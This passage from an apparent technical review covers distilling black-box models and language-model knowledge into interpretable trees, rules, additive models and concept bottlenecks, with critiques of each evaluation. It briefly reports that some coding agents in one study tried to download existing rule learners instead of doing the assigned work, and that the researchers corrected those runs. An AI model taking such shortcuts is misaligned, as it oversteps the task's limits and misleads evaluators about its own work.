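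| Variant | Better | Equal | Worse | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint search | 10 | 2 | 8 | +0.2 |
| Grid search | 11 | 0 | 9 | +0.9 |
| Teacher in function phase only | 9 | 1 | 10 | −0.6 |
| Teacher in connection phase only | 11 | 2 | 7 | 0.0 |
| Best of the four on each dataset | 17 | 2 | 1 | +2.9 |

Only the last row looks like a clear success, but it comes from picking the best variant after seeing the test scores. If the teacher made no difference, the five networks for each dataset would differ only by chance, and the one trained without a teacher would come first about one time in five. The best of the four variants would therefore beat it on about 16 of the 20 datasets, close to the 17 observed. A fair comparison would choose the variant on validation data and use the test data only once.

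The largest gain, 15.6 points on a liver dataset, came from the grid search, which Suh and Jha ran with a single random seed. The other three variants gained between 0.5 and 4.6 points on that dataset. Without it, the grid search's average gain falls to 0.2 points. Some gains may well be real, but the results don't show that any variant reliably improves a logic network.

The distilled networks needed only about 200 to 180,000 logic-gate operations per prediction, compared with 7 to 94 million for their teachers. One network for detecting hepatitis C uses four of the 12 available features. For one patient, eight units voted for "disease" and seven for "healthy", and a reader can trace the eight votes back to thresholds on three blood tests.

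Using a teacher cut the training time on the census dataset from about 13 hours to three, but Suh and Jha still had to try four combinations of α and T, which they note can run in parallel. If each run takes three hours, the four need about 12 hours of computing in total. The search they skipped may have run in parallel too, so using a teacher shortened the wait but didn't necessarily reduce the computation. They could use an oversized network because a program simplifies the logic after training.

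### Tabular foundation models as teachers

In all these experiments, the teacher learned from the same kind of data as the student. A tabular foundation model is instead pretrained on other tables. The best-known example, TabPFN, is a network pretrained on large numbers of synthetic tables. To predict a row in a new table, an engineer gives TabPFN that row along with the labelled rows, and its weights stay fixed. It is accurate on small datasets but opaque.

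Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, used TabPFN to choose the structure of an additive model. Such a model sums one curve per feature, and a person can plot and read each curve. It can't express an effect that depends on two features together unless it has a separate term for that pair. Nine features form 36 pairs and 84 triples, and including them all would make the model unreadable.

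Their method, TabDistill, hides different combinations of features from TabPFN and records how its prediction changes. Suppose revealing a car's age raises the predicted price by 200 euros, revealing its mileage raises it by 300, and revealing both raises it by 900. The extra 400 is an interaction. An algorithm called SPEX estimates such effects for each row without trying every combination. TabDistill counts which interactions appear most often across rows, includes the top few in an additive model, and trains that model on the true labels rather than on TabPFN's predictions. TabPFN is used only to narrow the search, like the reference ensembles for optimal trees.

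Jia and colleagues compared nine ways of choosing interactions on 35 regression and 44 classification datasets, all with fewer than 2,000 rows and ten features. The main comparison was between TabDistill and FAST, the standard method, which considers only pairs of features. When the model could include one interaction, TabDistill had an average rank of 1.8 for error on the regression tasks, and FAST had 3.6. With eight interactions, the ranks were 4.2 and 4.9. On classification, FAST did slightly better on one of the three measures, AUROC, when the model had five or six interactions.

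Ranks don't show how much the error fell, and these may exaggerate the difference. Seven of the nine methods were versions of TabDistill, so a rival that did slightly worse than all of them would drop seven places. TabDistill could also choose triples, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the teacher's guidance from that of a more flexible model.

In a case study of 1,538 used Fiat 500s, TabDistill picked out a three-way interaction between longitude, latitude and model type, because the price pattern across regions differed between sport and other models. FAST can't find this interaction, and RuleFit, a rule-based method, missed it. With ten interactions from TabDistill, the additive model had an average error of 536 and the best overall performance of the three methods. Jia and colleagues warn that TabDistill can also pass on spurious interactions from the foundation model,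 and that it is slow on large datasets.

Craig, Huang and Panigrahi (2026), in *Interpretable AI with local distillation*, keep the student even simpler but fit a new one for every prediction. Each student is a lasso, a linear model with a penalty that sets many of its coefficients to zero. For a new case x*, it minimises

½ Σ Sⱼ (yⱼ − xⱼ · β)² + (μ / 2√n) (t* − x* · β)² + λ Σ |βₖ|

The first term fits the training data, where yⱼ is the true outcome of case j. The weight Sⱼ is larger when the teacher's prediction for case j is close to t*, its prediction for the new case. A training case whose prediction is one standard deviation away gets 37% of the weight of one with an identical prediction, and at two standard deviations it gets 2%. The second term adds the teacher's prediction for the new case as an extra data point. The number μ is the error of a single lasso for all cases divided by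 the teacher's error, and n is the effective number of neighbours. If μ is 1 or less, the teacher is no better than the single lasso, and the method returns that lasso.

On a dataset of cars' fuel economy, μ was 2.03 and the typical n was 141, so the teacher's prediction counted as much as about 24 neighbouring cars. The mean squared error was 10.81 for a single lasso, 5.25 for TabPFN and 5.59 for local distillation. In the local models, the number of cylinders helped predict fuel economy among the least efficient cars but not among the most efficient ones. The single lasso did not use it.

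Local distillation beat the single lasso on all 17 datasets, with a median gain of 0.11 in R², and recovered a median of 94% of TabPFN's advantage. On nearly every dataset, using both the neighbour weights and the teacher's prediction matched or beat using either alone. To show which coefficients to trust, Craig and colleagues refit each model 100 times with a little random noise and report how often each feature stays in the model. In a breast cancer study with 17,322 genes, the typical local model selected 94 genes, but only about 15 stayed in more than 90% of the refits.

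A reader can check how the equation for one car adds up, but can't safely use its coefficients to work out what the prediction would be if the car were different. If the car were heavier, for example, the teacher's prediction would change, and so would the neighbours and the equation. The teacher must also stay in use, since every new case needs its prediction.

Choosing neighbours by predicted outcome can also mix cases that get the same prediction for different reasons. Craig and colleagues tested this on simulated data with known coefficients. The method recovered two of the three varying coefficients well, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.79 between true and estimated values. For the third, the correlation was only 0.14 to 0.34, because cases with very different true coefficients had similar predicted outcomes.

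### Smoothing the teacher first

An accurate teacher can still be hard to imitate, because neural networks often learn functions with sharp local changes that a short formula can't reproduce. In *Teaching the Teacher*, Dhar, Fong and Motani (2026) distil networks into equations using symbolic regression, an evolutionary search through formulas built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. To make the teacher easier to imitate, they train it with a penalty for changing too quickly. They use two versions of this penalty. The Jacobian penalty measures how much the output changes when the inputs change slightly around each training case. The Lipschitz penalty limits the size of the network's weights, which limits how quickly the output can change for any input.

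Smoothing makes the teacher less accurate. On California house prices, a modest Jacobian penalty lowered the teacher's R² from 0.77 to 0.63. Over 20 datasets with 50 trials each, the average student R² still rose by 0.053 with the Jacobian penalty and 0.036 with the Lipschitz penalty, compared with students of unsmoothed teachers. Both gains were statistically significant, and students of teachers trained with the Jacobian penalty did better on every dataset.

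More than half of the total Jacobian gain came from three datasets. On one of them, about football players, R² rose from 0.11 to 0.33. The median gain was about 0.03, and many equations remained poor, with R² below 0.5 on 14 of the 20 datasets. Dhar and colleagues also used the training data to choose the penalty strength from eight values for each trial, so the smoothed pipeline seems to have had eight attempts to the standard pipeline's one. Because evolutionary search varies a lot from run to run, it would have been fairer to run the standard pipeline eight times and keep the best result. The 20-dataset comparison also leaves out equations fitted directly to the data, so it shows that smoothing improves distillation but not that distillation is worth doing.

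### Students that beat their teachers

On two of Suh and Jha's datasets, the best logic network was more accurate than its teacher, with 86.6% against 83.8% on heart disease and 58.7% against 56.7% on eye movements. Suh and Jha suggest that the soft labels acted as regularisation, keeping the student from fitting noise in the training data. Picking the best of four variants could also explain part of the gain, since the other three were all less accurate than the teacher on heart disease. In the breast cancer study, local distillation had a squared error of 0.148 and its teacher 0.150, a negligible difference.

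A student can outperform its teacher. Most of these students also learn from the true labels, which can correct the teacher's mistakes, and a simpler model may be unable to copy the parts of the teacher's behaviour that reflect noise. For anyone deciding whether to train a teacher, it matters more whether the student gains from the teacher's knowledge or would do just as well with any softened labels.

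Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, tested this by replacing the teacher's output with equal probabilities for every class. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the student's target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each other class. This is label smoothing, a standard form of regularisation that needs no teacher. In experiments with more than 4,000 neural networks for images, sound and text, the equal probabilities often improved accuracy more than a real teacher did. Students became measurably more like their teachers in some settings, but often only slightly.

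When the resemblance was substantial, agreement with the teacher rose more on the teacher's mistakes than on its correct answers. This may be partly because two competent networks already agree on most of the cases that one of them gets right, which leaves little room for agreement to rise there.

Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, reached the opposite conclusion when they gave the student less data than its teacher. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, students trained on a tenth of the teacher's examples were 35.4% accurate with plain labels. Label smoothing raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points and distillation by 25.5. When students had all the teacher's examples, they were 74.4% accurate with plain labels, and smoothing added 0.5 points and distillation 2.1. Despite its data efficiency, distillation took more computation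 than ordinary training in two of three language-model set-ups, because the teacher also had to process the text.

These two sets of results are compatible, because a teacher that has seen far more data than its student has much more knowledge to pass on than one trained on the same examples. Lanzillotta and colleagues also show that a weak teacher can help or harm its student. On a dataset of 8,144 car pictures, a teacher with 55.0% accuracy produced a student with 73.8%, compared with 70.2% for a student trained on labels alone. On a much larger set of food pictures, the student of a teacher with 70.8% accuracy reached only 75.1%, compared with 81.8% for labels alone.

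All these students were neural networks, but the same control is missing for the soft trees and logic networks. Their teachers learned from the same data as the students, which is when regularisation is the strongest rival explanation. Frosst and Hinton note that the lower nodes of a tree see few examples and overfit easily. Training their trees with equal probabilities in place of the teacher's would show how much of the two-to-three-point gain depends on the teacher.

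Label smoothing cannot explain why the ordinary trees of Liu and colleagues improve on the Gini trees. Gini impurity is the same as the squared-distance criterion applied to labels written as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Smoothing those labels shrinks every squared distance by the same factor, so the algorithm chooses the same splits and the largest class in each leaf stays the same. Apart from any luck in a single run, the gains must therefore come from what the teacher's logits add about individual cases.

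## Language models as the source of rules

The teachers in the previous sections had learned from examples of the task or, like TabPFN, from artificial tables whose columns have no meaning. A language model has learned from text, so it can suggest rules before it sees any data. For predicting diabetes, it might propose testing whether blood glucose is below 140. The language model supplies the knowledge here, much as biologists did for KBANN, whereas a person supplies it when people's instructions are translated into policy trees.

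### Knowledge passed on as extra words

A Tsetlin machine classifies text using clauses. Each clause is an AND of conditions, such as "the text contains *election* and does not contain *match*". For each class, half the clauses vote for it and half vote against it when they match a text. If 12 clauses for "sports" and 3 against it match, the score for "sports" is 9. The machine picks the class with the highest score.

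Every clause has a counter for each possible condition, and includes the condition when the counter is in the upper half of its range. When a clause matches a text it should match, training tends to raise the counters of the conditions that the text meets. When it matches a text it shouldn't, training raises the counters of conditions that the text fails, until the clause stops matching. People can read the resulting clauses, but the machine has no information about words beyond its training texts, so a clause that requires "film" doesn't match a review that only uses the word "movie".

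*LLM-Guided Semantic Bootstrapping for Interpretable Text Classification with Tsetlin Machines* (Gao, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model GPT-4o to fill this gap. GPT-4o first lists "sub-intents", specific reasons why a text might belong to a class, such as "positive due to plot" for a film review. It then writes 200 artificial texts for each sub-intent. The first 50 stay close to real examples, the next 50 vary the sentence structure, and the last 100 bring in synonyms and modifiers. This order is meant to give the Tsetlin machine stable word patterns before the vocabulary widens, although the published prompts ask for new vocabulary at all three stages.

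A first Tsetlin machine learns to recognise the sub-intents from these texts, using 150 clauses for each sub-intent. Its clauses can require a word to be present but cannot require a word to be absent, and its training reinforces useful words more strongly than usual. Words whose counters end training well inside the upper half of their range become cue words. For "positive due to plot", these include "story", "twist" and "engaging".

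The first machine then predicts each real text's sub-intents and adds the cue words from the matching clauses to the text. A second, ordinary Tsetlin machine trains on these enlarged texts with the true labels. It receives words from the first machine but no clauses, so this is not a warm start like KBANN's.

The table gives accuracy, except in the last row, which gives F1 (a score that combines precision and recall). GloVe, an older source of word knowledge, represents words with similar uses as similar lists of numbers.

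| Dataset | Plain machine | With GloVe | With language model | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topics) | 88.34 | 90.12 | 93.10 | 94.75 |
| R8 (8 news topics) | 96.16 | 97.50 | 97.88 | 97.49 |
| R52 (52 news topics) | 84.62 | 89.14 | 94.45 | 94.26 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 90.62 | 90.88 | 92.10 | 93.46 |
| SST-2 (short film phrases) | 75.61 | 76.38 | 85.24 | 94.00 |
| Cancer abstracts | 77.42 | 78.78 | 81.90 | 82.90 |

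Using the language model raised the plain machine's scores by 1.5 to 9.8 points. With it, the machine matched BERT on the two sets of Reuters news but trailed it by nearly nine points on short phrases. Gao and colleagues took all the other scores from earlier papers, so differences in preparing the data may account for some of the gains. They also acknowledge that they ran no full ablations, which makes the cause of the gains harder to identify. Two useful ablations would be training the plain machine directly on the artificial texts and learning the cue words from real texts alone.

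Their own examples suggest that the method adds a component at prediction time, although they say it adds none. In the review "A crazy ride with a twisted ending", preprocessing drops the rare words "crazy" and "twisted". The first machine then adds "plot", "twist" and three other words, and the clause "plot and twist and ending" matches. It couldn't match without those additions, because the review doesn't contain "plot". New texts must therefore also pass through the first machine, though not through the language model.

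This makes the final machine harder to read than a plain one. Its explanations may include words that aren't in the text, and a reader has to look at the first machine to find out why they were added. In another example, the sentence "There was no evidence of immunosuppression" gains the words "immune", "suppression" and "evasion" and receives the label for immune evasion. Gao and colleagues count this as a corrected error, but the added words don't reflect the "no". They note that the first machine's clauses capture negation poorly.

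### Trees from prompts

A more direct approach is to ask the language model for the rules. *Oh LLM, I'm Asking Thee, Please Give Me a Decision Tree* (2024) prompts the model with one example tree, the features of a new task, and the depth of the tree it should write. In *Zero-Shot Decision Tree Construction via Large Language Models*, Carrasco, Urrutia and Abeliuk (2025) build the tree with the usual greedy algorithm, which measures how well each split separates the classes. The language model estimates the probabilities needed for this measure, which are normally calculated by counting cases. Neither method uses labelled data.

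Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompts to Trees*, combine a language model's knowledge with a few labelled cases. From the feature names alone, the model writes at least ten single-condition rules and rates its confidence in each from 1 to 10. An ordinary program then builds the tree. At each node it tries the rules with the highest confidence first and picks the one that best separates the labelled cases. If none helps, it moves down to the next confidence level. Finally, the language model is given the path to each leaf. If it assigns a different class a probability above 0.7, the leaf's label changes to that class.

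The worked example has four patients, two with diabetes. The language model generates the rules "glucose below 140" with confidence 10 and "body mass index below 30" with confidence 9, followed by weaker rules. The program puts body mass index at the root, which separates one healthy patient from the other three and lowers the average Gini impurity from 0.50 to 0.33. Since the program tries the glucose rule first, that rule can't have separated these four patients, presumably because all were below 140. With so few cases, chance can keep the language model's highest-confidence rule out of the tree.

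The next table shows percentage accuracy by number of labelled examples per class, averaged over ten training samples. All the language-model trees used Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model. The figure for trees without data is the better of the results from the two methods above.

| Dataset and method | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursery applications: language-model rules plus examples | 76.2 | 76.2 | 78.4 | 81.8 | 84.0 |
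| Ordinary greedy tree | 35.1 | 60.2 | 78.6 | 80.3 | 80.1 |
| Logistic regression | 50.5 | 55.8 | 67.0 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Tree without data | 48.5 | 48.5 | 48.5 | 48.5 | 48.5 |
| Diabetes: language-model rules plus examples | 66.2 | 76.4 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 77.0 |
| Ordinary greedy tree | 51.9 | 54.6 | 62.4 | 66.3 | 68.6 |
| Logistic regression | 54.2 | 61.8 | 67.4 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| Tree without data | 72.9 | 72.9 | 72.9 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
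| Spam: language-model rules plus examples | 78.2 | 81.1 | 83.6 | 83.9 | 84.3 |
| Ordinary greedy tree | 63.9 | 72.3 | 74.3 | 70.5 | 75.7 |
| Logistic regression | 68.5 | 79.0 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 83.5 |
| Tree without data | 73.2 | 73.2 | 73.2 | 73.2 | 73.2 |

As with KBANN, the head start helps most when examples are scarce. With 16 examples per class, logistic regression had caught up on two of the three tasks. On diabetes, accuracy was lower with one example per class than with none, and it stopped rising after four. Each test set had only 100 cases, so differences of a few points mean little.

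Across eight datasets with two examples per class, the method averaged 75.3%, compared with 62.6% for trees from a single prompt and 56.4% for trees built step by step. The single-prompt average is probably too high. The single prompt's best result by far was 94.6% on Iris, a classic dataset of flower measurements, and the published prompt includes an example tree that classifies the same flowers. Qiu and colleagues reused the original code and prompts, so the model had apparently seen a solution for Iris. Without Iris, the averages are 72.6% for their method and 58.1% for the single prompt.

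Building a diabetes tree took about 20 seconds, while the step-by-step method took 17 minutes and used 30 times as much text. The final check of the leaves raised accuracy by about 8% on diabetes and 2% on spam. Some of the knowledge therefore enters after the labelled cases have shaped the tree, and it can change predictions based on those cases.

### Agents that test their own rules

In *Talking Trees* (Yakushev, Shutova and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 works on a decision tree using the training data, a short description of the task, and tools for printing the tree, cutting or replacing branches, and selecting the cases that reach a node. It can also write and run code, check the tree on validation data and revise it, for up to 20 rounds. Each tree took at most ten minutes and 30 cents to build, and the finished tree makes predictions without a language model.

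On 17 small datasets, these trees beat tuned greedy trees on 16 and came within 0.1% on the other. The gains were modest, averaging about 0.016 AUC on the eight two-class tasks. TAO, a tree learner that isn't greedy, did better on two datasets. Black boxes such as TabPFN usually did much better than any single tree.

The ablations suggest that testing contributed more than general knowledge. They cover three tasks: predicting fitness class attendance (scored by AUC, higher is better), classifying annealed steel (log loss, lower is better) and predicting aircraft wing noise (typical error, lower is better).

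| Version | Fitness | Steel | Wing noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.818 | 0.138 | 2.96 |
| No description or feature names | 0.813 | 0.125 | 3.51 |
| Greedy tree on the agent's features | 0.802 | 0.174 | 2.81 |
| One response, no testing | 0.692 | 0.541 | 5.36 |

Removing the description barely changed the first two results. It made the wing-noise tree worse in this experiment but better in a second one. A greedy tree trained on features the agent had prepared recovered much of the benefit, so part of the agent's contribution was choosing and transforming the inputs.

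An agent can also follow instructions that aren't in any dataset. When told to make predictions move in a sensible direction as certain features rise, the agent did so for every tested case in the COMPAS data. Its AUC was 0.71, compared with 0.62 for a greedy tree. When told to reduce gender bias in predictions of school performance, the agent did so, but bias by parents' education, which the instructions hadn't mentioned, increased.

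Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, give the language model a smaller job. Their system, CLIPPER, takes over an older rule learner called SLIPPER and replaces only the step that searches for the next rule. In each round, the language model sees up to 100 labelled cases and writes one rule as a short Python function. The program then scores the rule on all the training data:

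α = ½ ln((p + ε) / (q + ε))

Here p is the total weight of the positive cases that the rule covers, q is the same for negative cases, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If p is 0.30 and q is 0.10, the rule's vote α is about 0.55. The program then multiplies the weights of the covered positive cases by 0.58 and those of the covered negative cases by 1.73. Both groups now weigh about 0.17, so adding the same rule again would not help, and the next rule has to capture a different pattern. To classify a case, the program adds the votes of the rules that cover it to a default score.

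The table shows average test error in per cent on seven tabular datasets. The language model was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which is small and cheap. It had a tool that counts the positive and negative cases a condition covers.

| Training cases | 100 | 250 | 600 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, one rule at a time | 24.8 | 23.2 | 22.8 | 22.4 | 22.2 |
| Language model, all rules at once | 25.4 | 23.9 | 24.1 | 24.8 | 24.2 |
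| SLIPPER's own search | 26.2 | 23.9 | 22.4 | 22.0 | 21.3 |

The language model was better with 250 cases or fewer and worse with 600 or more. When the prompt also included the best single condition that SLIPPER's search found for each feature, CLIPPER did better at eight of nine training sizes. That version takes its statistics from SLIPPER and information about what the features mean from the language model. Showing the language model more cases didn't help.

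Swapping the language model inside CLIPPER changed the error by at most 1.5 points. General coding agents given the whole task did about as well as CLIPPER when they ran on frontier models, but cost roughly 10 to 25 times as much. The agents often wrote their own search programs. Some tried to download existing rule learners, and Kumar and colleagues detected and corrected those runs.

Python rules can also do things a tree of thresholds can't, such as finding a creatinine value in a doctor's note and checking whether it is high. On five sets of short texts, with 750 training cases, CLIPPER had an error of 14.8%, compared with 26.0% for SLIPPER, which can only test whether a word is present.

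### Knowledge or memory

A language model may do well on a public dataset because it saw the dataset in training. *Elephants Never Forget* (Bordt, Nori and Caruana, 2024) tested for this and found that language models had trained on many popular tables. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) reports that this work showed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised many of these tables word for word, and that studies of language models on tables almost never check for such contamination. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) reports that memorisation tests miss contamination in smaller and open models, and proposes multiple-choice questions about real and altered rows instead.

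A tree with seven tests can't store the answers to hundreds of test cases, so memorised rows matter less when the language model writes a tree than when it makes the predictions itself. But the model's training text may also include published analyses of the same data, and the model may reuse the features and thresholds that worked in them. Its rules would then score higher on a famous dataset than on a hospital's own records.

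One control is to hide the names of features and classes. When Kumar and colleagues replaced them with meaningless labels, CLIPPER's average error with 250 cases rose from 22.7% to 23.8% on eight datasets. This removed its advantage over SLIPPER, which doesn't use names and had an error of 23.1%. The result confirms that the advantage came from the names, but it doesn't show whether they helped the language model use general knowledge or recognise the dataset, because hiding them removes both kinds of help.

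For a cleaner test, Kumar and colleagues used economics abstracts whose labels appeared after Gemini's training ended. With 750 training cases and access to the raw text, CLIPPER had an error of 6.9%, compared with 8.4% for SLIPPER. When CLIPPER could use only the presence of words, as SLIPPER does, its error was 9.0%. This restricted version had beaten SLIPPER by 9.6 points on the five older text datasets. Contamination could explain the difference, but so could the subject, since knowing which words indicate praise or spam helps more than knowing the vocabulary of economics. With only 50 training cases, the restricted version had a lower error than SLIPPER on the new data (13.6% compared with 17.7%), which is good evidence that some of Gemini's knowledge is real.

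Qiu and colleagues hid names on six newer datasets, two of them synthetic tables from 2025. Accuracy fell in 22 of 24 comparisons, by 20 points on average, and the drop was at least as large on the synthetic tables, whose rows the models can't have memorised. The size of the drop is misleading, though, because hiding the class names left the models to guess which class was which. On a two-class tumour task, three of the four models scored 33% to 35%, well below chance, so they may have separated the classes fairly well but swapped the labels. The experiment also tested the language models' own predictions, not the trees.

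Yakushev and colleagues kept the true description of each dataset but shuffled every column and the training labels, leaving nothing useful to learn. A tree that the agent had simply written down from memory should still have worked on the intact test data, but the AUC on the fitness task fell to 0.515, about the level of chance. This rules out blind copying. It doesn't rule out that the agent remembered a good tree, because the validation data were shuffled too, and the agent would have seen such a tree fail and discarded it.

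In another experiment, the agent received the diabetes data without glucose and was told only that this measurement would be available later. The agent added glucose to the tree from general knowledge, and the tree did about as well as one built with the real values. No method that learns only from the table could do this. However, the diabetes table is a widely used public benchmark, so GPT-5 may have learned the right threshold from it.

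### Stated rules and used rules

A rule can fit every available example and still be wrong. In *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026), two language models had to adjust a decision rule to match a set of records, and both left out the same term. Their versions agreed with every record but made 1,575 errors on the full range of possible cases. A person who knew the domain could have caught the mistake by reading the rule, while more records of the same kind might not have exposed it.

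Language models are also unreliable when they describe their own decisions. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) asked a model to make predictions on 20 simple two-feature tasks and state the rule it had used. Both the predictions and the rule matched the data in six tasks. In four others, the predictions were largely right but the stated rule gave a different boundary, so it can't have produced them. In the remaining ten, neither was right. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (2024) found that GPT-3, GPT-4 and smaller models stated either the expected rule or one that contradicted the examples in their prompt. Its reviewers found no case of a model giving an unexpected rule that accurately described its behaviour.

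Other studies compare models' statements about individual features with those features' measured effects. One measure, SHAP, estimates how far each feature pushes a prediction up or down. On financial tables, *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) found that the direction stated by one model, Gemma-2-9B, agreed with SHAP 50% of the time, and 57% when the researchers also asked for reasons. The model probably infers the direction from the feature's name. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025), for example, a model gave the conventional answer that a high ratio of debt to income makes repayment less likely, but SHAP showed that high ratios had the opposite effect on its predictions. *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations* (2025) measured importance by removing features one at a time. In one comparison across models, the correlation between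 the stated and measured importance of features ranged from −0.20 to 0.66, and only the highest value was statistically significant.

Whether a language model uses the rules it states matters when the rules are meant to explain the model, but not when they replace it, as CLIPPER's do. Qiu and colleagues describe their goal as a tree that approximates the language model's ability to classify, but their main experiments measure accuracy, not agreement with the model. On the tumour task, Qwen2.5 was 85.5% accurate when it classified patients directly, while the tree built from its rules and two examples per class was 76.0% accurate. If the test cases were comparable, the two gave different answers for at least 9.5% of patients on average, so the tree can't be a fully faithful account of how Qwen2.5 reaches its answers.

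## Image classifiers rebuilt from a trained network's features

People can read a tree that tests a blood glucose level or a number of prior offences because, unlike a pixel, each means something on its own. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, and the brightness of one point is almost no help in telling whether the picture shows a cat. The result of the test may also change if the cat moves slightly. Even on handwritten digits, which are centred and similar in size, ordinary trees did much worse than Frosst and Hinton's soft trees, which weigh all 784 pixels at every node.

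The earlier layers of a trained image classifier do the hard part, turning pixels into a few hundred or thousand features that change little when an object moves. The last layer usually just computes a weighted sum of these features for each class. Several methods therefore keep the features and replace only the last layer with a model that people can read. The features themselves remain opaque, so how useful the resulting classifier is depends on whether people can name the features accurately.

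### A tree built from the last layer's weights

In *NBDT*, Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2021) turned a trained network's last layer into a "neural-backed decision tree". That layer has a weight vector for each class, with one weight per feature. The method scales each vector to length 1, then repeatedly merges the most similar classes or groups until they form one tree. Each group gets the average of its classes' weights.

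Suppose a network has two features and four classes. The last column gives each class's weighted sum for an image whose feature values are 3 and 5.

| Class | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1, 0 | 3.00 |
| Dog | 0.96, 0.28 | 4.28 |
| Bird | 0, 1 | 5.00 |
| Plane | −0.6, 0.8 | 2.20 |

The cosine similarity is 0.96 between cat and dog, 0.80 between bird and plane, and at most 0.28 for any other pair. The root of the tree therefore separates cats and dogs from birds and planes. The average weights are (0.98, 0.14) for the first group and (−0.3, 0.9) for the second, so the image scores 3.64 and 3.60. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 51% and 49%.

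A strict tree would follow the 51% branch at the root and predict "dog". Wan and colleagues instead multiply the probabilities along each path. Dog has a probability of 78% within its group and bird has 94% within its own, so the totals are 0.51 × 0.78 = 0.40 for dog and 0.49 × 0.94 = 0.46 for bird. The tree predicts "bird", as the original network does, because bird's higher probability within its group outweighs the small difference at the root.

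The method names each group by looking up its classes in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns by meaning, and choosing the most specific category that contains them all. A group of cat and dog is named "mammal". A group of bird and plane gets a name as vague as "object", although the network probably groups them because both appear against the sky. The method bases these names only on the class labels and doesn't examine what the features respond to.

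Ordinary training optimizes the last layer to separate individual classes, not groups of classes. Wan and colleagues therefore add a second loss, the cross-entropy between the correct class and the tree's path probabilities, and increase its weight as training proceeds. The table shows accuracy for models that all use a ResNet18 network.

| Dataset | Classes | Original network | Tree without the extra loss | Tree with the extra loss |
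|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.97% | 94.38% | 94.82% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 75.92% | 61.93% | 77.09% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 64.13% | 45.51% | 64.23% |

Converting a finished network directly lowers accuracy by up to 19 points, and training with the extra loss recovers nearly all of that. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and a stronger network, the tree reached 76.60%, compared with 77.23% for the original. But where possible, Wan and colleagues retrained the network with the new loss instead of lightly adjusting the finished one, so the tree describes a different network from the original. Retraining also improved the ordinary last layer. On TinyImageNet that layer reached 66.55%, so using the more readable tree there lowers accuracy by 2.3 points.

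The node names have some validity. A node labelled "animal or vehicle", from a network trained on ten classes, correctly sorted images from 71 unfamiliar classes 74.8% of the time. The ordinary network predicted a class in the correct group 66.1% of the time.

The evidence that the trees help people is weaker. In one survey, participants saw three images and had to pick the one the model had misclassified. They succeeded in 237 of 600 attempts when shown the tree's decisions and in 87 of 600 when shown heat maps of the important pixels, but random guessing would give about 200. The survey hid the last decision in each path, where 37% of the tree's errors occur. In another survey, participants classified badly blurred images with advice from both the tree and an ordinary network. They agreed with the tree in 312 of 600 responses and with the network in 167. Wan and colleagues see this as a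 gain in trust, but the extra trust was unwarranted because each model was right 30% of the time.

### Directions for human concepts

To score images on human concepts such as "stripes", Yuksekgonul and colleagues use 50 pairs of pictures per concept, with and without it. The direction c for the concept is at right angles to a linear boundary between the two sets. An image with features f gets the score

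score = (f · c) / (c · c)

A penalty pushes many of the weights to zero in the linear layer that takes these scores as input. If nobody has labelled pictures for a concept, its direction can come from CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space. CLIP's text encoder turns the word "stripes" directly into a direction, but this works only if the network being converted is CLIP's image encoder.

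The original design, in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), trains a network to predict the concepts first and then the class from them, which requires concept labels for the training images. The paper's experiments suggest that concepts are harder to recover from a finished network. The average correlation between predicted and true concepts was 0.72 with linear probes on such a network and 0.84 with a trained bottleneck. The main benefit of starting from a trained network is that it needs fewer concept labels. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that a bottleneck trained from scratch needed 20 times as many to reach similar accuracy on bird species.

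Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, removed the need to label concepts by hand. They asked the language model GPT-3 for the important features of each class, things often seen near it, and broader categories it belongs to. A program then deleted concepts that were too long, nearly identical to a class name or to each other, or rarely visible in the images. For each remaining concept, CLIP scored every training image, and the method learned a weighted sum of the network's features that rises and falls with those scores. It dropped concepts whose scores the features couldn't reproduce well. The network can be of any type, because CLIP is used only to label the concepts.

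The next table compares the versions on two sets of small photographs, using the same network.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 88.8% | 70.1% |
| Concepts from labelled pictures | 77.7% | 52.0% |
| Concepts from CLIP's text half | 83.3% | 60.0% |
| Label-free | 86.4% | 65.1% |
| Concepts from CLIP's text half, plus residual path | 87.4% | 69.1% |

On ImageNet, the label-free model used 4,505 concepts, with 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class. Its accuracy was 71.95%, compared with 76.13% for the original network. An equally sparse layer on the unnamed features reached 74.35%, so sparsity accounts for 1.8 points of the loss and replacing features with concepts accounts for the other 2.4.

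The residual path in the last row of the table is a second linear layer that takes the features directly as input and adds its output to the concept layer's. Yuksekgonul and colleagues train it after fixing the concept layer, so that it supplies only what the concepts miss. It recovers most of the lost accuracy, but people cannot interpret it.

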